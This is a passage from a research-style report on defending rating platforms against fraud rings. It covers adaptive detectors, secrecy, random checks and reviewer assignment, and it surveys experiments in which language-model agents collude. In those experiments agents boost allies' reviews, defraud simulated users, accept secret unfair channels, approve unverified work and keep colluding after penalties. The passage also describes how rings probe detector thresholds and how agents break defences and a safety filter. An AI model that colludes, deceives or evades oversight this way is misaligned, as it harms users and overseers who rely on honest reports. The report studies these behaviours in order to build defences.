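The table has very little evidence on graph-based detectors. Its countermeasures are mostly limits, blocks and suspensions, whose effects are easy to notice. The Facebook researchers tested SynchroTrap, but it caused no major loss, so there was no recovery to time. A ring that loses accounts to a density search or a neural network might take much longer to find the cause, because whether the detector flags an account depends partly on what other accounts have done. None of the four studies measured how long that takes.

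## Detectors designed for an opponent who adapts

Once fraudsters on Facebook and Instagram noticed a countermeasure, they often found a way around it. In *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020) claim more generally that a fixed detector will always miss some fake reviews if the people posting them know how it works. Even fraudsters who don't know can keep changing tactics until one succeeds. They have only a limited number of tactics to try because detectors rely on a handful of strong signals. Published papers describe these signals, as do websites that explain how they spot fake reviews.

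But a few missed reviews are not enough to keep a ring profitable. The ring must also be able to learn the detector's rule, some profitable pattern of ratings must escape that rule, and switching to that pattern must cost less than the pattern earns.

These conditions don't always hold. At Dianping prices, the ring in the running example loses money if the density threshold is 2. It would still lose money if the platform published that threshold, as long as account prices stayed the same and the ring couldn't reuse its accounts. FRAUDAR's limit on hidden ratings doesn't depend on secrecy either. At a threshold of 4, however, the ring can make a profit, so knowing the threshold would help it.

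A platform can therefore try to prevent any of the three conditions. Secrecy, random checks and delays make the rule harder to learn. Combining detectors or limiting each rater's influence leaves fewer profitable patterns. Making accounts more expensive raises the cost of switching.

### Detection as a game

Suppose a platform can run only one of two checks on each campaign, and a ring has two ways to post 100 reviews. The table uses invented numbers to show how many reviews survive.

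| The ring's tactic | Platform checks for bursts | Platform checks for density |
|---|---|---|
| Quick posting from many accounts | 20 | 100 |
| Slow posting from few accounts | 80 | 40 |

If the ring knows that the platform always checks for bursts, it posts slowly and keeps 80 of its 100 reviews. If the platform always checks for density, the ring posts quickly and keeps all 100. But if the platform tosses a coin to choose the check for each campaign, the ring keeps 60 on average with either tactic, even if it knows the odds. With any other odds, one of the two tactics would let the ring keep more than 60 on average.

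The ring's best mixture is to post quickly a third of the time, which also gives it 60 reviews on average whatever the platform does. These two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own.

### How Nash-Detect works

Dou and colleagues' system, Nash-Detect, searches for such an equilibrium between five attacks and five detectors. Four of the attacks use "elite" accounts, meaning those with more than 10 reviews. One of these picks elite accounts at random, and the other three pick the ones that look least suspicious according to belief propagation, a density measure and a set of behavioural features, respectively. The fifth attack uses new accounts that post one review each. The detectors are FRAUDAR, fBox, two belief propagation methods called GANG and SpEagle, and a method that scores behaviour.

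The simulated spammer has a probability for each attack. The platform has a weight for each detector and adds up their weighted scores, so it uses all five at once instead of choosing one at random. Both sides begin with equal weights and play 50 rounds:

1. For each target, the spammer draws an attack and posts fake five-star reviews.
2. The platform ranks all reviews by their combined score and removes the fake ones in the most suspicious 1 percent.
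3. Nash-Detect estimates how much revenue each target gained from the fake reviews that remain.
4. The spammer raises the probability of the attacks that earned the most. The platform changes its weights so that the costliest missed reviews would have ranked as more suspicious.

The estimate in step 3, called the practical effect, uses coefficients from research on Yelp:

0.035 × (rise in average rating) + 0.036 × (rise in average rating from elite accounts)

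If fake reviews raise both averages by one star, the target gains 7.1 percent of its baseline revenue. Training penalizes the detector for each missed review according to that review's share of this gain. A missed review from an elite account therefore usually carries a larger penalty than one from a new account.

### What the Yelp tests found

Dou and colleagues used three sets of Yelp reviews. The smallest, YelpChi, had 67,395 reviews of 201 businesses, and the largest, YelpZip, had 608,598 reviews of 5,044 businesses. They removed accounts already labelled as fraudulent and added their own fake reviews, ranging from 450 across 30 targets in YelpChi to 9,000 across 600 targets in YelpZip.

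A detector could catch most fake reviews without much reducing their practical effect. For every detector except FRAUDAR, that effect fell only slightly as recall, the share of fake reviews caught, rose from 0 to 80 percent. Dou and colleagues explain that detectors can catch many unimportant reviews from new accounts while missing a few influential ones from elite accounts.

The formula may exaggerate this result. On YelpChi, the attack with random elite accounts had a practical effect of about 4.9, or 16 percent of baseline revenue for each of the 30 targets. The attack with new accounts posted the same number of reviews but gained only 2 percent per target. Under the formula, that difference implies a four-star rise in the average elite rating, which is possible on a five-star scale only if nearly every earlier elite review gave one star. More likely, the calculation treats a business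 without elite reviews as having an elite average of zero. If so, a single five-star elite review that the detector missed would add 18 percent of baseline revenue, no matter how many others the detector caught.

The same test shows which attack worked best against FRAUDAR alone.

| Attack on YelpChi | Practical effect against FRAUDAR |
|---|---|
| Random elite accounts | 4.8962 |
| Elite accounts that look least suspicious by density | 4.8959 |
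| Elite accounts that look least suspicious by behaviour | 3.0716 |
| Elite accounts that look least suspicious by belief propagation | 1.4203 |
| New accounts with one review each | 0.5771 |

Choosing elite accounts at random worked as well as the attack designed to evade density searches. Random choice spreads the reviews across many accounts, which lowers the block's density. If 100 accounts post 450 reviews on 30 targets, the plain density score is 450/(100 + 30), or about 3.5. If the same 15 accounts post all 450, the score is 450/(15 + 30), or 10. The attack based on belief propagation may have failed because it reused accounts in this way.

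In tests by Dou and colleagues, attacks using random elite accounts came within 0.1 percent of the best result against all five detectors. This is good evidence that each detector is weak on its own. The paper also concludes that a spammer who knows the detector can choose the best attack against it, but the tests don't show that a spammer needs to know which detector the platform uses.

Nash-Detect ended up giving the most weight to FRAUDAR and GANG. In tests with new attacking accounts, attacks had less practical effect against Nash-Detect than against any single detector on the two smaller datasets. FRAUDAR alone did better on YelpZip, where many of the attacking accounts had more than 100 reviews and formed dense blocks that FRAUDAR easily found. Even a perfect detector would have missed some fake reviews on YelpZip, because the cutoff was the most suspicious 1 percent, or about 6,200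 reviews, and there were 9,000 fakes.

### Attacks that nobody put into the game

The equilibrium protects a platform only against the attacks included in the game. If the ring in the coin-toss example discovers that posting slowly from many accounts leaves 90 reviews after either check, it will switch to that tactic, and the platform's guarantee of 60 will no longer hold.

Dou and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their simulated spammer never used camouflage, for example, because it rated only its targets. They also ran a version in which the fake reviews were spread over up to 15 days and included four-star ratings, and Nash-Detect still did better than the worst case for a single detector. They repeated the training with one attack left out, but this doesn't show how well the resulting detector would work against that attack.

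In the main test, the attacks were equally likely for each target, whatever weights the detector had learned. Nobody searched for a new way around the finished detector, so its success doesn't show that it can withstand an adaptive ring. Training a graph neural network on simulated attacks has the same limitation. A platform can add a new tactic and retrain, but only after someone thinks of the tactic or catches a ring using it.

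### Making the rule harder to learn

A platform can also try to stop rings from finding out which tactics work. The simplest way is to keep its thresholds secret, but a ring can still estimate them by seeing which ratings survive. If it knows that the density threshold is between 1 and 8, it can post a block with a score of 4.5 and see whether the platform deletes it. Each test halves the range, so the ring can narrow it to about 0.2 with five tests, which take little more than five batches of accounts.

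Honest raters lose more from a secret rule, because if it removes their review, they don't know what looked suspicious and have little to say in an appeal.

Keeping a decision rule secret can also lead to more errors, according to research on strategic classification, which studies people who change their behaviour to get a favourable decision. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. Suppose a bank requires a credit score of 600 because it expects applicants to raise their scores artificially. Many reliable applicants could reach 600 but wrongly believe 590 is enough and stop there, so the bank rejects them. Few people started with a score between 590 and 600, but many end up there, so a small misunderstanding causes many errors.

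In experiments with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that keeping a classifier secret can greatly increase its errors, and that secrecy can do the most harm to applicants with few social connections to learn from. They also found cases where secrecy reduced errors.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who know only the past rules and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each rule gets γ times the weight of the one that replaced it. They prove that hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. This is a worst case, and it assumes that the decision-maker finds out after each decision whether it was correct, but a rating platform often never finds out.

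Neither model is about colluding rings. The bank benefits when reliable applicants understand its rule, but a platform gains nothing when a ring understands its filter. The results are more relevant to honest reviewers, who might avoid reviewing three restaurants in one evening for fear of triggering the filter.

**Random checks** make it harder for a ring to learn which tactics a platform can detect. Suppose a platform checks 30 percent of campaigns, and the check always catches a certain tactic. A ring that tries the tactic once has a 70 percent chance of success. It would need nine successes in a row before the chance of escaping every check by luck fell below 5 percent. But the ring may not need to know whether the tactic is detectable, because with a 70 percent success rate it makes money unless being caught costs more than 2.3 times the profit from a successful campaign.

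Random checks treat honest raters unequally. Two people may have equally unusual habits, but only one loses a review, and the platform will struggle to justify the difference on appeal. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) proves that a decision-maker who uses randomness can benefit from revealing its random choices. However, the proof assumes people react predictably and without malice, so it doesn't imply that a platform should tell rings which campaigns it will check.

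**Held-back signals** are ones that a platform records but doesn't yet act on. It might record which accounts share a phone, wait a year and then remove all the suspicious groups at once. During that year, the ring can't learn by testing that phones matter, because the platform removes no ratings for that reason. Meanwhile, fake ratings that the platform could have removed continue to mislead buyers. A family that shares a phone can't explain this before the removal, or afterward if the platform hides its reason.

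A platform can also disclose part of its rule. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a model in which the decision-maker gradually reveals enough for qualified people to pass but too little for unqualified people to cheat. For reviews, this would work only if the information helped honest raters more than rings. Advice to keep receipts might help honest raters more, as long as the ring's reviewers don't buy anything.

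**Delayed enforcement** lengthens the feedback delay, the time before a ring can tell whether the platform caught it. The services that DeKoven and colleagues studied on Instagram didn't react when Instagram removed their follows a day after they were made. If each density test takes a month instead of a day, five tests in a row take five months. Testing 31 thresholds at once would give the ring the same precision in one month, but would take far more accounts.

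Shoppers see the fake ratings during the delay, and honest raters may no longer have their receipts by the time their reviews disappear. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes a way to act at once without alerting the attacker, by letting suspected phishers see their own messages while hiding them from everyone else. This works less well for ratings, because the customer who paid for them can count them on the product page. Wrongly suspected users also have no reason to appeal, because everything looks normal to them.

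Waiting is especially harmful when an attack spreads quickly. Stein and colleagues would rather accept a 2 percent false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1 percent rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Rating campaigns don't usually spread from user to user as phishing does, so platforms can probably take longer to respond to them.

A platform can also choose its response case by case. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a system on Instagram and Facebook that learns which responses reduce abuse with the least harm to ordinary users. The system significantly reduced scraping, the automated copying of data, with no reported harm to users, but rings that sell ratings may react differently from scrapers.

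### Raising the cost of every tactic

A ring that knows the rule may still lack the resources to get around it. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend signals that are hard for attackers to change. When Facebook filtered phishing messages by their text, attackers simply added punctuation and images. When Facebook also filtered by IP address, they had to use networks of hijacked computers and proxies.

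**Costly identities** apply the same idea to accounts. At a density threshold of 4, the ring in the running example needs 40 accounts to serve 10 customers, who pay $300 in total. The ring makes a profit if accounts cost $6 each but loses money at $8. A platform might raise the price of an account by requiring a phone number or a deposit.

Such a charge can hurt honest raters more than the ring. Each of the ring's 40 accounts posts five ratings, so an $8 account costs the ring $1.60 per rating. The average user in the Amazon sample wrote 1.2 reviews and would pay $6.67 per review. A platform can narrow this gap by closing fake accounts before the ring can reuse them. Stein and colleagues point out that this also lowers how much an attacker can sensibly invest in each account. Neither the charge nor early closure makes hijacked accounts more expensive, because their real owners have already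 paid.

**Caps on influence** reduce what a ring gains from the ratings it manages to post. Suppose accounts less than a year old can make up at most 20 percent of a restaurant's average. If the restaurant has 20 older honest ratings that average 3.5 stars, five-star ratings from new accounts can raise the average only to

0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.8

whether the ring posts 20 of them or 2,000. Without the cap, 20 would raise it to 4.25.

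Honest newcomers also lose influence, and the ring has more reason to buy old accounts. Reviews from high-ranking Dianping accounts sell for higher prices, which suggests that giving elite reviewers extra weight has a similar effect. If a platform instead caps ratings per account, a ring can create more accounts, so the cap works best when accounts are expensive. Facebook also limited how often people could report content and considered their reputations, because attackers tried to misuse its reporting system.

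### Assigning raters at random

A ring has much less control if its members can't choose what they rate. Conferences already assign reviewers to papers. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows how to add randomness to these assignments while keeping good matches.

Let S<sub>rp</sub> be the quality of the match between reviewer *r* and paper *p*, and F<sub>rp</sub> the probability of assigning them to each other. The conference sets a maximum probability Q<sub>rp</sub> for every pair. The algorithm then maximizes the expected match quality, which is the sum of

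S<sub>rp</sub> × F<sub>rp</sub>

over all pairs, while keeping every F<sub>rp</sub> at or below Q<sub>rp</sub>. In the experiments, the probabilities for each paper usually had to add up to three, because it needed three reviewers, and those for each reviewer to no more than six.

The algorithm then draws an actual assignment with these probabilities. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a 50 percent chance of getting each of two papers, and each paper needs one reviewer. Separate coin tosses could leave one paper with two reviewers and the other with none, so the algorithm in effect tosses one coin to decide who gets which paper. In larger cases, it finds loops of undecided reviewer-paper pairs and shifts probability around each loop until at least one pair reaches 0 or 1. It chooses the direction at random, with odds that leave each pair's overall probability unchanged.

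Jecmen and colleagues prove that this method always finds the best assignment within the limits, in time polynomial in the number of reviewers and papers. A colluding reviewer can change S<sub>rp</sub> by bidding dishonestly, but no bid can raise the probability of assignment above Q<sub>rp</sub>.

A test of the method used data from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. In a simulation of the usual system, the reviewer who was the eighth-best match for a paper never got it without bidding, but could guarantee the assignment by bidding only on that paper and marking all others as uninteresting. Even the hundredth-best match succeeded more than a quarter of the time. Limiting every reviewer's chance of getting any given paper to 50 percent kept 90.8 percent of the best possible match quality.

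The limit protects a paper from one colluder much better than from a ring. If six members each have a 50 percent chance of reviewing a colleague's paper, they can fill all three places, because 6 × 0.5 = 3. Holding a ring of 20 to an average of at most one friendly reviewer per paper would require a limit of 1/19, or about 5 percent. That would reduce match quality further and may be impossible at a small conference. One of the test datasets had only 24 reviewers, so a limit of 10 percent would have provided an average of 2.4 reviewers per paper.

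A conference can also refuse to assign two reviewers from the same group, such as a university, to the same paper. On the ICLR data, with random groups of 15, this caused no further loss of quality. But the conference has to know the groups, and a ring can recruit from many universities. Setting separate limits for arbitrary pairs of reviewers makes the problem NP-hard.

Random assignment avoids the false accusations that detectors can cause. But Jecmen and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that it doesn't identify any colluders, and that all papers may get less suitable reviewers because of a few dishonest people.

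Review sites usually let people choose what to rate, but they could invite a random sample of buyers instead. If a restaurant had 1,000 verified diners, including all 20 members of the ring, and the site invited 50, it would invite one ring member on average. But the other 950 diners, nearly all of them honest, could not leave a rating.

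## What AI agents have done when they could collude

The adaptive opponents described so far were people, or simulated spammers that chose from a fixed list of attacks. A ring could also consist of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. These agents can hold accounts, write reviews and message each other, and researchers have begun to test whether groups of them collude.

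Some of these experiments provide little evidence about evading detection. In some, the researchers told the agents to collude, which tests their ability but not their inclination. Many had no detector, and in those that did, the agents could react to it only if they knew about it or experienced its effects.

### Agents that review each other

The experiments closest to a rating ring have agents review each other's papers. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference in which 50 agents wrote and reviewed papers for 10 rounds. Ten of them belonged to two rings of five. The researchers told these ten that they were in an informal alliance and let them give an ally's paper the top score, whatever its quality. All reviewers knew that a dishonest score carried a 1 percent risk of an audit and a two-round suspension.

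Li and colleagues ran the game with two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash. Ring members gave allies the top score 94 to 98 percent of the time on average. They did so about as often when the researchers told them to count only their own accepted papers as a success.

The audit was too weak to be much of a test of deterrence. In a larger version of the simulation, where a formula makes the decisions instead of a language model, an agent had about 0.29 papers accepted per round, and an ally's top score changed the outcome for about 31 percent of the papers that received one. A 1 percent risk of missing two rounds therefore lowered a reviewer's expected total by about 0.006 accepted papers, while a top score raised the ally's by about 0.31. The risk was 1 percent in all the games with language models, so we don't know whether a higher risk would have deterred the models.

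Ring members also harmed outsiders more than their goal required. In some games, reviewers could mark down a competitor's paper. Ring members running on DeepSeek did this in 75 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for reviewers outside the rings. When the researchers told members to count only their own papers, they still did it in 39 percent of cases. The formula showed no such effect under the same goal.

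A ring gains far more from this loyalty when the conference grants reviewers' bids than when it assigns papers at random. With the formula and 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 got 0.24 percent of its papers accepted through collusion under random assignment, and 71 percent when the conference granted 30 percent of members' bids on each other's papers. In the second case, each author has 19 allies bidding, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>19</sup>, or 99.9 percent, however many other reviewers there are.

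The reviewers in *CABAL* were language-model agents, and its designers told the colluders which papers to help. The designers also told some colluders to write the most favourable plausible review, so any subtlety was instructed. The colluders placed the highest possible bid on every one of these papers, while honest versions of the same agents did so for 16 to 18 percent of them. As a result, 72 to 77 percent of the papers got at least one friendly reviewer, up from 28 to 30 percent. Friendly reviewers scored the papers about two points higher on a 10-point scale than honest reviewers of the same papers did.

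In a test with 18 colluders among 140 reviewers, FRAUDAR flagged 97 reviewers, including 15 of the colluders. Choosing 97 reviewers at random would have caught 12 or 13 colluders on average. The designers ran the detectors on the recorded bids afterwards, so the agents could not react to the results.

*Agents-as-Peers* (2026) studied bias among 12 agents that scored each other's answers to test questions. The scores agreed well with the correct answers, but they were also affected by seeing who had written an answer. An agent that responds to names could in principle favour an ally, although the study did not test collusion.

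### Reputation in agent markets and social networks

Agents can also abuse a reputation system without forming a ring. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a market in which both buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o. Sellers tried to maximize profit and secretly chose the quality of their goods, and buyers gave each purchase a thumbs up or down. Sellers exploited weaknesses in the reputation system without being told to cheat. For example, ratings appeared only after a delay, so a seller could profit from false advertising before anyone saw the complaints.

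Another version of the market reduced deception by letting sellers back a claim with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. But only buyers could rate, so sellers couldn't endorse themselves or each other, and the market doesn't show how agents would run a rating ring.

Coordinated accounts have already appeared on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), accounts under 136 names posted the same code for creating cryptocurrency tokens 2,411 times. The paper suggests that a few operators controlled many of the accounts. If so, this was an ordinary network of fake accounts whose owners used AI, and it provides little evidence about whether agents choose to collude. Nobody tried hard to hide the coordination, since identical posts are easy to find. *MoltGraph* (2026) records Moltbook's interactions over time for research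 on detecting coordinated agents.

Fake support for a post works much like a fake rating. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all language-model agents. They told the fraudsters to trick as many users as possible into sending money, but let them decide whether to work together. When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-R1, 15 percent of their posts received a comment from at least one accomplice. These fraudsters also commented far more than those running on GPT-4o, which helped keep their posts near the top of users' feeds.

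In tests by Ren and colleagues, fraudster agents running DeepSeek-R1 cheated 41 of the 100 users when they could coordinate in private, and 17 when they couldn't. Refusals were rare with nearly all the models tested.

### Colluding without instructions

The colluding reviewers and fraudsters were doing what the researchers had asked or invited them to do. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tests whether agents would accept an unfair advantage voluntarily. In two four-player games, one about bluffing with cards and one about sharing resources, Zeng and Rudzicz offered players a private channel to one other player, or secret advice on how to win. They told players that this was unfair to the others, and players could refuse without a penalty.

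Ten of the 12 models accepted the unfair tools at least 98 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused them, but both accepted at least some of the time when a neutral description left out the unfairness. Under that description, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the advice about half the time. Claude had also refused fair tools that were open to everyone, so its earlier refusals may not have been objections to cheating.

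When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximize survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice 14 percent of the time, down from 100 percent, though it still always accepted the private channel. The games had no detector, and the other players didn't know about the alliances.

Agents that accept a private channel don't necessarily use it to cheat. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on tasks such as scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients. The researchers gave two members of each team a private channel and measured collusion in two ways. A language model scored the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. The researchers also calculated how much more each agent could have gained by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If each member of the pair could have gained two more points and each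 of the other agents five, the pair had an advantage of three.

| Instructions to the pair | Models whose pairs gained an advantage in their actions | Models whose messages scored at least one point higher for collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team instructions | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximize your joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Both columns compare the pair with a pair that had no private channel. Under ordinary instructions, the result for actions is weak evidence on its own, because about half the models would show some advantage by chance even if the channel made no difference. An extra channel also helps two agents coordinate honestly, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge.

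The more useful finding for rating platforms is that agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Agents sometimes planned to collude and then chose actions that didn't carry out the plan, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Models whose messages scored higher for collusion didn't tend to gain a larger advantage. A graph-based detector uses only actions, so it could catch a ring whose messages look innocent but would miss one that plots and never posts a rating.

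Nakamura and colleagues also told some pairs in the hospital task to help themselves without reducing the team's overall result, so here too the instructions included hiding. Pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources did this well. A platform that checked only the overall result would not have detected the collusion.

Nakamura and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, when they raise the risk that agents coordinate towards a goal other than the one they were given. The report is about a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

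### What holds a group of agents together

Agents that are supposed to compete can find it hard to keep colluding as their number grows. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a simulated market with no detector. The researchers told them to maximize profit, not to collude. Prices still ended up above the competitive level.

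| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two language-model agents | 22% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |
| One language-model agent and one simple learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |

Keppo and colleagues argue that the simple algorithm, which learns prices by trial and error, couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. Language models of different sizes didn't have this problem, and the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

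These results don't apply well to a ring that sells ratings. Sellers who keep prices high always have an incentive to undercut each other, while accounts that belong to one operator have no competing interests. A closed ring of independently owned agents is more like the group of sellers, because a member can accept endorsements without returning them.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied a setup close to a closed ring of two. Two agents repeatedly checked code and then approved or rejected each other's work. The rules allowed approval only after reading the partner's complete log, but the log was always too long to send, so an honest agent had to reject everything. The agents earned points for judging the work correctly, and the work was usually correct, so approving it without the log earned more points than rejecting it. Nobody told the agents to collude, but many pairs began approving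 each other's work regularly.

Cahyono then replaced one member of each pair by erasing its memory. With the points switched off, the newcomer never approved anything, but the remaining member still approved unverified work in 56 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. With the points still on, collusion often returned. Pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents with one experienced member started colluding within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both members were new. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always started colluding within five rounds, with or without an experienced member.

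Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs when the newcomer used a different model. So if a platform suspends only part of a ring, the remaining members may collude with the replacements. Erasing both memories ended the collusion while the points were off, but erasing only part of them usually didn't.

"Collusion" may be a harsh word here, because the agents were working around a rule that no approval could satisfy. Once the researcher allowed complete logs and planted faulty work, the agents that had colluded before approved the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, whereas a real rating ring would approve bad work too.

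### How agents responded to checks

Cahyono's experiment also gives the clearest evidence of agents changing their behaviour after a penalty. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which both agents approved each other's unverified work, after collusion had formed.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| The points stopped, and the agents knew | 56 | 100 | 97 |
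| Each unverified approval cost 10 points, with no explanation | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Each one cost 10 points, and a message named the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |

The explanation made a large difference for GPT-6-Luna and a small one for the other two. Similarly, the services on Instagram reacted to blocks they could see but not to delayed removals. However, the penalty applied to every unverified approval for four rounds, so the agents could only obey or accept the penalty. They could not hide a violation, and the experiment can't show whether they would have looked for a way to do so.

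Halfway through a simulation, Ren and colleagues attached warnings to all the fraudulent posts and to private chats. With DeepSeek-V3, the number of cheated users fell from 15 to 10, but the share of private chats that ended in a payment rose from 45.8 to 50 percent. The researchers see this rise as a sign that the fraudsters had adapted to the warnings.

The evidence for that is thin. Eleven successes in 24 chats would give 45.8 percent and twelve would give 50, so a single chat may account for the difference. The warnings may also have kept cautious users from starting a chat. Those who did chat would then be more gullible on average, which would raise the success rate even if the fraudsters changed nothing. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only other model in this test, the success rate fell from 52.9 to 46.2 percent.

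Closing accounts worked much better. Ren and colleagues had a language model score each account's risk from its public posts and comments, and remove accounts that scored above a threshold. The model caught about three-quarters of the DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters without removing any innocent users, and the number of users cheated fell from 15 to 3. These figures don't show whether the remaining fraudsters had changed their tactics.

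*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers in simulated auctions colluded more when they could message each other. Oversight could curb this collusion, but urgency could keep prices coordinated despite it. Cahyono describes the oversight as monitoring combined with limits on messages. Some of the effect may therefore come from the limits, which make collusion harder even for sellers that don't react to being watched.

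Li and colleagues tested a simple reciprocity check, but only on agents that used the formula to choose their allies. Two reviewers who boosted each other twice within five rounds had a 30 percent chance of being caught. In a group of 100, this reduced the average number of allies from 74 to about 50. The accepted papers were still worth 35 percent less than in an honest conference, compared with 40 percent less without the check. The formula already included the risk of detection, but it could only decide which alliances were worth having and couldn't invent ways to hide them, such as returning favours in a circle.

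### The experiment that is missing

| Study | Did the researchers tell agents to collude? | Detector or other check | Did the agents know of it? | Did they change because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, language-model games | Told them of an alliance and let them boost allies | Audits of 1% of dishonest scores | Yes | Can't tell, because the risk never varied |
| *CABAL* | Yes | FRAUDAR and others, run afterwards | No | They had no chance to |
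| Lei and colleagues | No | Buyers could challenge claims backed by a deposit | Yes | Sellers deceived buyers less |
| Ren and colleagues, warnings | Told them to defraud users, left cooperation to them | Warnings on posts and in chats | The chats showed them | Claimed for one model, on thin evidence |
| Ren and colleagues, account removal | Same | A language model that removed suspicious accounts | Unclear | Not measured |
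| Nakamura and colleagues | Only in some runs | A language model that scored messages | The main tests gave them no feedback | Auditing the private channel reduced collusion, but the reason is unclear |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | No, but offered them secret tools | None | No detector to know of | No detector to react to |
| Keppo and colleagues | No | None | No detector to know of | No detector to react to |
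| Cahyono | No | A penalty for every unverified approval | Only when a message explained it | One model mostly stopped, two changed little |

None of these studies measures how AI agents adapt, over repeated rounds, to a graph-based detector of rating rings. *CABAL* has the closest setting, with a ring, a graph and FRAUDAR, but it covers a single round of bidding and the agents never see the detector's results. Cahyono's agents are penalized repeatedly, but they act in pairs and cannot choose whom to rate. Ren and colleagues' simulation removes accounts, much as a platform would, but its detector reads posts and comments instead of searching the graph for dense blocks.

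To fill the gap, researchers could let a ring of agents post ratings among honest users, run a density search after every round and suspend the accounts it flags. They could then count how many rounds the ring takes to adapt. They would also need to run a second ring without a detector for comparison, because agents may change their tactics for reasons other than detection.

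## How much faster AI agents could adapt

Nobody has timed a ring of AI agents against a changing graph-based detector, so claims about their speed rest on reasoning and on tests from related fields. The argument for a large speed-up is that agents can read the published detectors, rebuild and test them offline, share what they find immediately, and change all their accounts together. Human rings can do all of this too, so the question is how much time agents would save.

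### Reading the published detectors

Public papers describe the methods behind FRAUDAR, fBox and SynchroTrap, yet the app reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed mostly had to guess why Google deleted their reviews. An agent that had read the papers could start with a list of likely causes and check the suspended accounts against it. If all 12 suspended accounts had shared phones and none of the eight surviving accounts had, the agent could notice the pattern within minutes, provided the ring had kept records.

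Published papers don't reveal which detectors a platform runs or where it sets the thresholds. Reading them may also help agents less than expected. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could break published defences for image classifiers. In early trials, giving an agent the paper about a defence didn't improve its chances and sometimes reduced them, because the agent got stuck on the code before the description became useful. Even providing a published attack on the same defence made no significant difference. Stronger models may make better use of what they read.

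### Rebuilding and testing them offline

The same benchmark has some of the best figures on how well agents can build working attacks on published defences. Each defence is meant to stop tiny changes to a picture from fooling a classifier. The agent received the defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and succeeded if its altered pictures cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half the normal level. Of the 75 defences, 51 were real research code and 24 were simplified versions from a course.

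| Attacker | Course versions broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest group of agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*. A complete run in the first version took 24 to 56 hours on one machine. If that covers all 75 defences, as seems likely, each took about 20 to 45 minutes and cost $0.51 to $3.74. These figures show that a failed attempt costs very little, but they don't give a speed-up factor without matching times for human experts.

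Much of the difficulty was in getting the code to work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the form it needed and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences that used an old version of the programming library TensorFlow. Carlini and colleagues themselves could not get most of the published defences they considered to run within a few hours.

Since those results, agents have devised attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods, according to *Claudini* (2026). Against one safety filter, the new attacks succeeded up to 80 percent of the time, compared with at most 50 percent for the older methods. Agents have also begun to work on graphs. In *S-GAP* (2026), they plan changes to a graph and test them on a surrogate GNN.

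A ring has a harder task than the agents in the image tests, which could examine the system they had to fool. The ring can rebuild FRAUDAR from the paper, but it lacks the platform's settings and full graph, so a tactic that works on its copy may fail on the real detector. MonTi's success, for example, depended heavily on which surrogate it used.

Some defences also keep working after the attacker knows about them, as FRAUDAR's limit on hidden ratings does. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes a defence for software that plants harmless decoys among real security flaws. The decoys reduced the number of real flaws that agents found by 39 to 60 percent, depending on the model, and by 37 percent when the agent knew decoys were present. Guessing where a flaw might be was easy, but checking the guess took effort. A ring has the same problem when it needs live accounts to check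 its guesses.

### Sharing findings at once

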